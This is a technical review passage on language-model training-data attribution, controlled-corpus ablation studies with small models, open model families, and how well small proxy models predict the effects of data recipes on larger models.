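Yu and colleagues traced the problem to what they call dilution. A document's score combines the scores of all its tokens, but only a few tokens state the fact. In a long document, the scores of the irrelevant tokens can outweigh the scores of those few.

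The usual loss, −log p for a token with probability p, makes this worse. Its gradient is −∇p / p. The researchers replaced this with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)), whose gradient is −∇p / (p(1 − p)). Therefore

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

When the model has learned a fact well, it may assign a probability of 0.99 to the token that states the fact. The factor 1 − p is then 0.01, so the token adds almost nothing to the document's score. An unpredictable item name with a probability of 0.2 has a factor of 0.8. Using the log-odds gradient removes this factor. Removing it makes sense if the model learned most from the important token earlier in training, when it was still unsure of it.

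Their other fix was to average only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. They tested both fixes on a plain gradient dot product, with 50 documents per fact and the misleading documents included. Without either fix, the method found 1% of the sources. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, using log-odds on all tokens raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Together, the two fixes improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points, averaged over all the CATT settings.

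A method could pass CATT by recognising documents that state a fact, whether or not they influenced the model. Yu and colleagues therefore also ran a retraining test on FTRACE-TREX, an existing set of real facts. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest and measured the fall in the model's accuracy, averaged over eight training runs. At the largest removal, log-odds increased the fall for TRAK from 8% to 40%. With both repairs, the fall grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product. Selecting the top tokens added very little to the benefit from log-odds.

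The best number of tokens to keep also varied between the CATT tasks. A researcher who doesn't already know the sources has no direct way to choose that number, so the log-odds repair is the safer of the two. Both repairs still need testing on long answers and on pretraining, because CATT uses one-token answers and fine-tuning on one task.

### Comparing gradients with simpler methods

BM25 beats gradient methods in some of these tests and loses in others. Yu and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks differed in text, questions and tasks all at once, which made the conflicting results hard to explain. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether the question and its source share words, and on whether the test measures how well a method finds supporting text or influential text. In Chang and colleagues' searches, BM25 was better at finding supporting text, while TrackStar was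 better at finding influential text.

Jiao and colleagues altered names in the training documents of their benchmark, DATE-LM, to reduce the advantage of BM25, which ranks documents by shared words. For example, they replaced "Microsoft" with "Google" in some documents so that the model learned a false but consistent fact. For Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 then placed 31% of the relevant documents in its top 50, while gradient similarity placed 63%. Comparing the model's internal activations also placed 63% there, without requiring gradients.

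Simple methods were competitive on DATE-LM's other tasks too. In one, the researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and used each method to rank the examples so that the unsafe ones came first. They scored the rankings by average precision, where 1 is perfect. For models based on Llama-3.2-1B, EK-FAC scored 0.609, while WildGuard, an existing classifier of unsafe text, scored 0.827. When the researchers added safe examples that looked similar to the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of harmful requests, EK-FAC's score fell to 0.334 and WildGuard's to 0.817.

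In the third task, the researchers used each method to choose pretraining text for a 1-billion-parameter model. After 30,000 steps, text chosen at random gave an average accuracy of 49.8% on seven tests. Gradient similarity gave 50.3% but used 11 times as much compute as random choice. A classifier that looks for educational text gave 50.6% and used 1.07 times as much. Gradient attribution is therefore hard to justify for filtering or selecting data unless it beats a classifier on the same task. An auditor who wants to know what influenced a model has more reason to use it, since a text classifier's scores don't depend on the model.

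### Signs of a bad attribution

Running the method on a few unrelated questions and counting the documents that recur can reveal some failures before any retraining. If the same documents top the list for every question, the ranking provides little information about any one of them. Chang and colleagues had this problem before they scaled their gradients and discounted common wording.

A check of an attribution method should cover the full corpus, because a small set of candidates can hide the method's faults. TRAK, for example, failed on a corpus of 19.6 million sentences, but the failure did not show when each fact had only 300 distractor sentences.

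Another warning sign is a ranking that follows shared words. Researchers can check for this by comparing the ranking with BM25's, or by rewording the question to see whether the top documents change. They can also add documents with similar wording but different content, as Yu and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues did. Some overlap with BM25 is harmless, since the text a model learned a fact from often shares words with a question about that fact. But if the two rankings are nearly the same, the gradients have added little beyond word matching.

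The most serious sign that an attribution is wrong is that deleting the named documents has no more effect than deleting random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* when they fine-tuned four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of training examples estimated to make a model most or least likely to decline unanswerable questions. They then deleted those examples or doubled their weight, and retrained with the rest of the data in the same order. The effects were unstable and no more reliable than those of changing random examples, and some were the opposite of what EK-FAC had predicted.

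However, when Luo and colleagues kept the same instructions but replaced the answers with refusals, the models declined to answer much more often, and the effect was larger than when they rewrote random examples. EK-FAC had found examples that a developer could rewrite to change the behaviour, but its scores did not predict the effect of removing them. Such a ranking could still help someone steer a model, but it would be poor evidence that the selected examples had caused the original behaviour.

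## Designing a study with small models and a controlled corpus

In attribution, researchers start from a model's behaviour and look for the training text that caused it. They can also work in the other direction by changing the text, training a model on each version, and measuring which behaviours change. This requires a controlled corpus, a training set whose contents the researchers know and can vary. Almost all such studies use small models to keep costs down.

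### The procedure

1. State the hypothesis before training. It should name the text to change, the behaviour to measure, and the expected direction of the effect.
2. Build matched corpora that differ only in the text in question.
3. Keep the number of tokens and training steps equal. Keep the other settings the same too, including the learning rate, which can change which of two datasets looks better.
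4. Train several models on each corpus with different random seeds.
5. Check that the models trained on the full corpus learned the behaviour, since otherwise there is nothing to lose. Then test the ablated models, the ones trained without the text. If they still show the behaviour, the text was unnecessary or the filter missed some of it.
6. Measure other abilities, and report any that changed.

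After removing text, *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) repeated some of the remaining sentences so that every model read the same number of tokens. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a slightly shorter run instead, but compared it with a run that was missing an equal number of random sentences.

Dai and colleagues also paired each ablated model with a model trained on the full corpus. Both started from the same random parameters and were trained on the sentences they shared in the same order, which reduced chance differences between them. If removing the text had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and the probability that all n pairs differ in the predicted direction would be 1/2ⁿ. That is 1/8 for three pairs and 1/32 for five, so three pairs can't reach the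 usual 5% threshold on this test, however large the effect is. Even with five pairs, the result applies only to the one data order they used throughout.

### Removing a grammatical construction

Misra and Mahowald studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun. They trained 12-layer models on 100 million tokens of English, roughly as much as a person hears while growing up, with three seeds per corpus. The construction occurred 2,448 times, in about 0.02% of utterances. A model passed a test item only if it preferred the normal phrase to all four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days", so random guessing would pass 6.25% of items.

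Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and models trained without the construction still scored 47%. Misra and Mahowald suspected that these models had generalised from more common phrases, so they removed those as well. When they removed phrases that treat a plural measure as a single thing, such as "a few days is all we need", the models gave unseen examples of the construction a probability 36.5% lower on average. Removing a much larger amount of random text had little effect. Removing phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine" also had little effect, although the researchers had expected them to matter too.

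An imperfect filter could have explained the 47%. In a hand-checked sample, the filter caught 17 of 18 examples, so some probably remained in the corpus. To test whether a few remaining examples could teach the construction, the researchers added 300 phrases with a scrambled word order, such as "ninety whopping a pages", to the corpus. If 300 examples were enough, the models should have started to accept the scrambled order, but their scores barely changed.

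*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that filtering out a range of constructions had little effect on judgements of grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy on three of their four patterns fell to around chance. The breadth of the filters probably explains much of the difference. Sindlinger and colleagues removed all sentences with reflexive pronouns. Dai and colleagues used a narrower filter, which removes sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", where a relative clause separates the pronoun from its noun. It keeps sentences such as "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", from which a model can learn the same agreement.

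Dai and colleagues searched for such indirect evidence without deciding in advance what it would look like. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they ranked the sentences with EK-FAC, set aside those that contained the pattern, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the models and tested them on sentence pairs not used in the ranking.

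Removing the indirect evidence reduced accuracy by 3 to 44 percentage points more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median difference of about 12 points. For the five patterns that occurred in at least 60,000 sentences, the researchers also removed 60,000 direct examples, which reduced accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence did.

Removing the evidence for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by only 0.3, so a general loss of ability can't explain the results. The size of the largest losses is harder to interpret, because many came from patterns that the full models had barely learned. Guessing gives 50%, and the full models scored 55% on one of these patterns and 31% on another. Dai and colleagues also did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters had missed. The study took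 270 retrained models and about 5,700 processor-hours.

### Inserting invented facts

A model trained on web text may have learned Abraham Lincoln's birthplace from a biography or from the same question in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this ambiguity by inventing 100,000 people. A program drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random and wrote them into a six-sentence biography. They pretrained models, mostly with 124 million to 302 million parameters, only on these biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

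Models trained on one fixed biography of each person could reproduce it but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly, according to *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Part 3.2 of the same series. Neither a larger model of 682 million parameters nor longer training solved this. Training on five reworded biographies per person, with the sentences shuffled, raised accuracy above 96%. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' activations and found that rewording had changed where the information was stored. After training on varied biographies, the activations for a person's name encoded the facts about that person, whereas after training on a single biography, the facts were spread over the other words of the text and could not be retrieved with a question containing only the name.

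Accuracy also depended on other text in the training data. When the researchers mixed the questions into pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning, accuracy was 86.6% even with one biography per person. Rewording some people's biographies improved answers about people whose biographies stayed the same, so a document's effect on a model can depend on documents about other people.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted the biographies to follow learning over time, using a 44-million-parameter model trained with five random seeds. They tested each person's facts in wordings the model had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting memorized text. They also calculated the lowest loss a model could reach without learning anything about individuals, which for an attribute with 100 equally likely values is the natural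 logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. A loss below that means the model has learned facts about particular people.

The models quickly learned which values were common and reached this baseline, then stayed there for a long time before they began to learn about individuals. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. A researcher who stopped training during the plateau would wrongly conclude that the biographies had taught the model nothing.

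In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts under conditions closer to ordinary pretraining. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. One model in each pair was trained on the plain corpus, and the other on the same corpus with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the insertions.

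The 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the same number of copies when it trained on the larger corpus. It needed fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model to memorise text. The smaller model had forgotten text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it remembered text from the last quarter better than text spread over the whole run.

The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and the model's general ability did not decline. Many insertions in one run might have affected each other, so Wei and colleagues trained three more models, each with only one category of inserted text, and got matching results. Random assignment also allows many comparisons within a single run, since passages with no copies serve as controls for those with 16, and this greatly reduces the computing needed. Comparisons between corpus sizes are less reliable, because there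 was only one model per condition.

### Changing the share of a source

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with educational web text and varied the proportions. They used Pythia models, a family made for research, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most training runs used 32 billion tokens.

A 70-million-parameter model trained on text containing 320,000 biographies memorized almost nothing from them when they made up 10% to 25% of the text, but its accuracy rose steadily above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a 30% share and reached 80% at a 40% share. A study that compared only shares of 10% and 20% would have found no effect, so researchers should test a wide range of shares.

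Raising the biographies' share from 10% to 40% of a fixed number of tokens also cuts the web text by a third and means the model trains on each biography four times as often. Gu and colleagues checked whether repetition alone explained the jump. They kept the share at 20% and trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens. That repeated each biography about 3,000 times, but the model's accuracy was still close to zero.

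Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by the model's limited capacity. Training favours whatever lowers the average loss most, so a small model uses its capacity for general web text until the biographies are common enough that storing them lowers the loss more. A larger model has the capacity to store them even when they make up a smaller share of the training data. Gu and colleagues therefore warn that a small model may reveal little about what a larger one would learn from a source that makes up a small share of the data.

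### What control buys and costs

These designs let researchers know why a model learned something. A model can learn an invented fact only from the documents that researchers put it in, and a randomly chosen passage differs from its controls only in how often it appeared in training. With ordinary text, a model may memorize a sentence because it is simple or because it appears many times, and researchers often cannot separate the two effects.

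The drawback is that the training text becomes unusual. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models only on biographies built from templates. Dai and colleagues used only Wikipedia, and their test sentences also came from templates, with a small vocabulary. Repetition is often extreme. In Part 3.3 of the *Physics of Language Models* series (2024), the same fact could appear 1,000 times during training. Gu and colleagues gave their biographies at least a tenth of the corpus in the experiments above, while Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's pretraining tokens. Hubble avoids much of this, but its largest corpus is only a thirtieth of the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.

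A narrow filter misses some of the examples it is meant to remove, while a broad one also removes related text, so a fall in performance may come from losing either the examples or the related text. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes a broad filter that removed some harmless sentences to avoid missing real examples, followed by a manual check of a sample of the filtered text. Researchers can also plant a known number of examples, as Misra and Mahowald did, to measure how much any missed examples would affect the model.

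Replacement text can be better or worse than the text it replaces. If a study replaces scientific papers on a dangerous subject with ordinary web pages, the model may lose scientific ability because the web pages are lower quality. A useful control is a second model trained with the same number of papers on harmless subjects replaced by the same kind of web pages. If the first model loses more ability than the second, the extra loss is more likely to come from removing the dangerous subject.

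Small models also fail many standard tests. The largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. On 1,000 questions with four options, guessing usually gives a score between 22% and 28%. If a model scores 25% whether or not a text is in its training data, the text may still have taught it something that an easier test could detect.

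Researchers can choose an easier test or measure probabilities instead of correct answers. In one Hubble model, memorisation of Wikipedia passages showed up in the loss after 4 copies, but in exact reproduction only after 16. More sensitive measures don't always give different results, however. Gu and colleagues found the same sudden thresholds in the loss as in accuracy.

### The case for studying training itself

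Developers usually deal with unwanted behaviour after training. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call this fixing things "in post", a term from film-making. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model as biased as before.

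Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, in addition to how the finished model produces it. They propose judging progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model before training ends, changing the course of training when it is going wrong, and eventually designing training that reliably gives the properties researchers want. Developers can already predict a large model's pretraining loss from smaller runs, but most other properties are much harder to predict.

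Their best example of progress is research on memorisation. The developers of Pythia predicted that models would remember text from late in training better than earlier text. The first experiments did not show this effect, but later ones with better methods did, as did the Hubble results. Bias is less well understood. If an image generator's training pictures of a profession contain the real proportion of women, its output does not match that proportion, and nobody knows what proportion each profession's training pictures would need for the output to match.

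Biderman and colleagues answer several objections:

- Engineering already works without a theory. They agree that it has been very successful, but reply that a fix found by trial and error may fail in the next, larger model.
- Training is too complex and too random for a theory. They reply that genetics and thermodynamics also deal with random processes, and that approximate rules are still useful.
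- AI systems can do the research themselves. They accept that this may be faster, but an automated process that produces better models without explaining them would leave people unable to foresee failures.
- Safety problems are too urgent to wait. They want to keep the quick fixes while looking for better ones.

The last reply is convincing within its limits, but the paper gives few cases in which understanding training has led to a better safeguard. The argument also depends on results from small models holding for larger ones, which a small-model study cannot establish alone.

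Biderman and colleagues point out that attribution studies often confuse the average effect over many training runs with the effect in a particular run.

### Fully open models available in 2026

Researchers who cannot pretrain everything themselves can build on fully open models, though definitions of "fully open" vary in strictness. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) require every dataset and every step that led to the model to be public, with no proprietary parts. Because the tracing has to stop somewhere, they treat widely used public datasets as starting points.

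At the end of November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five small models meant as a modern successor to Pythia. It comes with 1,707 checkpoints, and even the smallest model does well above chance on multiple-choice questions. Ai2 has also published every stage, checkpoint and data point of Olmo 3, whose models are larger. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes two models released with their data, code and main checkpoints. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) covers Marin, another family, which its developers train in public. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) lists several smaller models as fully open, including SmolLM3 and YuLan-Mini.

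| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion | Ai2 |
| Hubble | 1 billion and 8 billion | 100 or 500 billion | Wei and colleagues |
| YuLan-Mini | 2.4 billion | 1.1 trillion | *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion and 32 billion | 5.9 trillion in the main pretraining mix | Ai2 |
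| Marin | 8 billion and 32 billion | 12.75 trillion for the smaller model | Marin |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 billion and 70 billion | Not compared here | *Apertus 1.5* |

The choice of model family can affect the result. The first Apertus models were trained with an objective that limits word-for-word copying (*Apertus*, 2025), so they are a poor guide to how much other models memorise. Marin's developers made several unplanned changes to the data while training their 8-billion-parameter model, so it is hard to separate the effect of a source from the effect of when it was introduced. Most of Olmicro's layers are recurrent, unlike those of the Pythia models.

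Of these families, only Hubble includes matched models with and without particular text. With the others, researchers have to create the comparison themselves. They can resume training from a checkpoint with different data, but this tests only changes to the later text. To test a change to the whole corpus, they have to pretrain from scratch. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one machine with eight processors, so five seeds on each of two corpora would take about ten days. The same design with the largest Olmicro model would occupy 16 such machines for about ten weeks.

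## Testing whether a data effect holds in a larger model

A controlled experiment establishes a data effect at one model size. To learn whether the effect holds for a larger target model, researchers repeat the comparison at several sizes and check whether results from the smaller models predict the result in a larger one. Most of this work compares data recipes, which are ways of assembling a training set, including its sources, their proportions, the filtering and the removal of duplicates.

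### A ladder of sizes

Researchers train models of several sizes, called a ladder, on the same recipes. They usually let the number of training tokens grow in proportion to the number of parameters. At each size they calculate the effect of choosing one recipe over another:

effect(N) = f(A, N) − f(B, N)

Here f(A, N) is the score of a model with N parameters trained on recipe A. Raw scores are a poor guide to whether a data effect holds, because larger models score higher on almost any recipe. Suppose the models trained on A and B score 40% and 38% at one size, and 65% and 64% at a larger size. Both scores have risen by about 25 points, but the advantage of A over B has halved from 2 points to 1.

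The next step is to fit a trend to the effects. Suppose A leads B by 4 points at 100 million parameters, by 3 at 200 million and by 2 at 400 million. The lead shrinks by a point with each doubling, so

effect(N) = 4 − log₂(N / 100 million)

This line predicts that A will lead by 1 point at 800 million parameters and that the two recipes will tie at 1.6 billion. Above that size B should win, although A won at every size in the ladder. Before relying on the line, the researchers should write down its prediction for 800 million parameters, then train both recipes at that size and compare the result with the prediction. A line through three points often fits well by luck, so the result at the held-out size is much better evidence than the fit.

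*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) fits formulas for mixtures containing German text to models of 101 million to 340 million parameters, then tests them on a model of 539 million. That model is only 1.6 times as large as the biggest one in the fit, so a successful test would support only a short extrapolation.

Chance differences between training runs also limit the check. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same recipe varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. With that much variation and three runs per recipe, the standard error of the difference between two recipes is about 1.6 points, so a predicted lead of 1 point would be impossible to distinguish from no lead.

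### Scoring a predicted ranking

With more than two recipes, researchers usually compare the proxy model's ranking with the target model's. Suppose five recipes rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in the proxy and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in the target. Four of the recipes have moved by one place, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4, and the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

Decision accuracy is the share of recipe pairs that the proxy ranks in the same order as the target. Five recipes form ten pairs. The proxy reverses two of these, the pair at the top and the pair at the bottom, so its decision accuracy is 80%. Random guessing would give a correlation of about 0 and a decision accuracy of about 50%.

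Both scores look good, but the proxy's first choice is wrong. If the target's ranking had been 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, the first choice would have been right and both scores would have been the same. A developer who can afford only one large run therefore needs more information than these scores provide.

How much the mistake matters depends on how far apart the recipes score in the target model. If the best two score 60.0 and 59.9, choosing the second hardly matters. Regret measures this as the target score of the best recipe minus that of the chosen one. A developer can reduce regret by training a large model on each of the proxy's top two recipes and keeping the better result. In the example this would find the best recipe, but it requires a second large training run.

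Rankings from real models can agree about as closely as the ones in this example. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter one, both fine-tuned on the same selections of examples. The paper treats the smaller model's ranking as an approximate signal and advises confirming the best recipe with a full evaluation.

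### Ten very different training sets

*Small-to-Large Generalization* tested how well small models predict the effects of large changes to the data. The MIT researchers used the six single-source training sets and four others produced by data selection methods. The target model had 760 million parameters, and the proxies had as few as 40 million.

Smaller proxies also trained on fewer tokens, so a proxy with 57 million parameters, 13 times smaller than the target, used 175 times less compute. Its losses across the ten training sets still correlated strongly with the target's on most of the six test sets, but less so on SQuAD (questions about a given passage) and TriviaQA (trivia questions). The 40-million-parameter proxy, which used 370 times less compute than the target, was still a good guide to the target's losses on every test set except those two.

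Small proxy models could be useful even when they scored no better than chance, as they did on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Their losses on it still moved with the target model's when the training data changed.

However, the ten training sets differed from each other far more than the ones a developer usually chooses between. Even if a small model's results distinguish training on Wikipedia from training on general web text, they may not correctly rank two similar filters of the same web text. With only ten points, a few extreme training sets can also produce most of a correlation.

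The researchers tested attribution on image classifiers, not language models. They computed TRAK scores on small classifiers, the proxies, and tested them on the largest one, the target. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the linear datamodeling score was 0.21 at best and no lower than 0.19 even with proxies 1,000 times smaller than the target. On CIFAR-10, the score fell sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller. Small classifiers therefore worked nearly as well for attribution as the large one. However, 0.21 is a low score, and the accuracy of a better method might depend more on the proxy's size.

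In the closest test on language models, the researchers estimated datamodels on proxies with 125 million to 760 million parameters and used each to select pretraining text for the 760-million-parameter model. All the selections gave much better results than random text on the two tasks tested. The benefit began to shrink when the proxy's compute fell to a quarter of the target's, whereas whole training sets could be compared across a 175-fold gap. The two experiments used different measures, but they suggest that choosing individual documents requires a proxy closer in size to the target.

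### Twenty-five recipes at fourteen sizes

Magnusson and colleagues, most of them at Ai2, ran a much larger test with recipes closer to those that developers consider. Their 25 recipes include well-known web corpora, versions of these with stricter filters, mixtures of two corpora in different proportions, and one corpus with its code, mathematics or Reddit posts removed. For each recipe, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size, or 1,050 models in total. At every size except the largest, they stopped the runs with the second and third seeds early.

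The target ranking came from the average accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests. Ranking the recipes with 150-million-parameter models, which take about 2% as much computing, gave a decision accuracy of about 80%. Twenty-five recipes form 300 pairs, so the ranking from the smaller models put roughly 60 pairs in the wrong order.

The computing needed for a good decision depended heavily on the test. For ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models predicted the better recipe well with 100,000 times less computing than the target. MMLU also took little computing to predict. HellaSwag gave little useful information until the proxies passed a certain size, after which decision accuracy rose steadily. SocialIQA was hard to predict at every size. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than guesses unless they came from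 partly trained copies of the target models.

A test's usefulness depends largely on how far apart the recipes' scores are and how similar the scores are across repeated runs of the same recipe. Changing the measure can improve either one. Magnusson and colleagues found that the average probability the small models gave to the correct answer was often a better guide than their accuracy. With this measure, decision accuracy on two programming tests rose from about chance to 80%. It did not help on two mathematics tests, where the small models' results still did not predict which recipe would give the larger models better accuracy.

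*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reuses these models to try other measures, and warns that loss on general text also predicts test results poorly. The choice of measure therefore needs a separate check on a larger model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* compared both models' losses on particular test sets, which is easier than predicting the target model's accuracy from a small model's loss.

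In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) found a lower limit on the size of useful proxies when they compared mixtures of web topics for the Olmo 3 project. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to 52 tasks. Proxies with at least 15 million parameters ranked the mixtures much as 1-billion-parameter models did, with a correlation of about 0.89 or higher. The correlation was only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters, a size that an earlier method had recommended.

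### Why fitted curves did no better than one size

Ranking recipes at a single size cannot predict a crossover, where one recipe overtakes another as the models grow. Fitting a curve to each recipe can, at least in principle. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing so. Their main one has two steps:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The first curve predicts the loss L on a test from the training compute C. As C grows, the loss falls towards a floor, E. The second curve converts that loss into accuracy. The researchers fitted the constants separately for each recipe and chose the recipe with the highest predicted accuracy at 1 billion parameters.

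None of the eight methods made better decisions than ranking recipes at a single model size with the same amount of computing. One likely reason is that fitting a curve requires models of several sizes, so the largest must be smaller than if the whole budget went to one size. Small models also give noisy scores, and a slight error in the slope of a curve becomes a large one far beyond the data. These errors can easily reverse the order of two recipes whose true results differ by half a point.

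The fits could still have outperformed the simple ranking if crossovers had been common enough. Magnusson and colleagues infer from the ranking's success that relatively few occurred between the small models and the target. But they also saw the recipes' trends cross frequently, and could not reliably separate real crossovers from noise. Their result applies to these curves over this range of sizes. Over a longer range, more recipes could change places, so a good fit would be more useful.

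### Rankings that depend on the learning rate

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every recipe at a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that developers tune the settings of a large run to suit the data they have chosen. On this view, the best recipe is the one that performs best after tuning, and a comparison at fixed settings may favour whichever recipe happens to suit those settings.

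Researchers tested 23 data recipes and found that their rankings were most sensitive to the learning rate. In one case, they trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and another on a version of DCLM with repetitive text removed more strictly. They did this at two similar learning rates that a developer might reasonably choose. At the lower rate, the original corpus gave a lower loss and better test results. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both.

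Their explanation starts from a single training step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the training data, v the gradient of the loss on the validation text (text kept aside for testing), and H the curvature of the validation loss. A step with learning rate η changes the validation loss by about

−η v · g + ½ η² gᵀHg

The first term measures how much the step points in a direction that lowers the validation loss. The second corrects for the curvature of the loss along the step. It grows with the square of the learning rate, so it matters little for tiny steps but can outweigh the first term for larger ones.

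Suppose that v · g is 3 for recipe A and 2 for recipe B, while gᵀHg is 10 for A and 2 for B. With η = 0.1, the loss changes by −0.25 for A and −0.19 for B, so A looks better. With η = 0.3, it changes by −0.45 for A and −0.51 for B, so B looks better. The order reverses at η = 0.25, although the data and the model stay the same.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the proxies with a very low learning rate, at which the first term determines the order. For pretraining language models, they advise a rate of 0.00001 to 0.000001, which is 30 to 300 times lower than the usual 0.0003 for their GPT-2 proxy. In their main comparison, between that proxy and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model tuned separately for each recipe, the low rate raised the rank correlation above 0.95. The paper's introduction gives the rate for this result as 0.00001, but the caption of the matching graph gives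 0.000001.

In another test, they used small models from three families to predict the ranking for a larger GPT-2 model. The rank correlations were below 0.75 at the usual learning rates and rose above 0.92 at low ones. For typical rankings, a correlation of 0.75 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 78%, close to the 80% that Magnusson and colleagues regard as a strong baseline. At ordinary settings, then, the two studies differ more in how they describe their results than in the results themselves. A correlation of 0.92 corresponds to about 88%, so even at low learning rates the small models would put roughly one pair in eight in the wrong order.

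When Wang and colleagues used proxies trained at the usual learning rate to pick only a few recipes, the best of those recipes could leave the target model's validation loss more than 0.25 above that of the best recipe overall. Proxies trained at a low learning rate consistently kept this gap, called the regret, small.

They also prove that low learning rates preserve the order of two datasets in random feature models, a simple kind of network that theorists can analyse exactly. The proof requires a wide enough network and does not cover the transformers used as language models. The main evidence is the experiments, which involved more than 20,000 training runs, with the targets tuned for each recipe.

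The researchers say that a model trained at a very low learning rate mostly measures how similar the training text is to the validation text. This is useful for choosing a corpus, and the method also improved predictions of most test results. But such a model learns little, so it is probably poorly suited to studying behaviours that appear only after long training. For example, it would be unlikely to show the threshold that Gu and colleagues found for memorising invented biographies.

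### Matching how often text repeats

Wang and colleagues trained on each text only once. Developers often repeat scarce, high-quality text, and then a short proxy run differs from the target run in a way that is easy to overlook. If a source has n tokens and makes up a share h of a run of T tokens, the model reads it

T × h / n

times. Suppose a source of 100 million tokens makes up half of a target run of 1.6 billion tokens. The target model reads it eight times. A proxy run with the same mixture but one-sixteenth of the tokens gets through only half of the source once. The proxy may then favour a large share of this source because it never experiences the repetition.

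In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy of shrinking the source by the same factor as the run. In the example, the proxy would use one-sixteenth of the source and read it eight times. They mixed a small set of Wikipedia articles with web text and looked for the proportions that gave the lowest loss on other Wikipedia articles. For a model of 1.17 billion parameters, a proxy run with one-sixteenth of the tokens missed the best share of web text, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.85 without the remedy and by 0.10 with it.

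Longer proxy runs also solved the problem without matched repetition. Extrapolating from four run lengths came within 0.014 of the best share, but those runs used 94% as many tokens as the target run. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, the single short run was further off with matched repetition (0.55) than without it (0.25).

These experiments varied the length of training but not the size of the model. Matching the number of repetitions may not be enough when the target model also has more parameters. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), the best number of repetitions among those tested was 48 for a 35-million-parameter model and 32 for a 50-million-parameter one, on all twelve corpora compared. Using the smaller model's choice raised the larger model's loss by 0.032 to 0.042. This increase is modest, but it appeared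 even though the larger model had less than 50% more parameters.

### Choosing tokens with a smaller model

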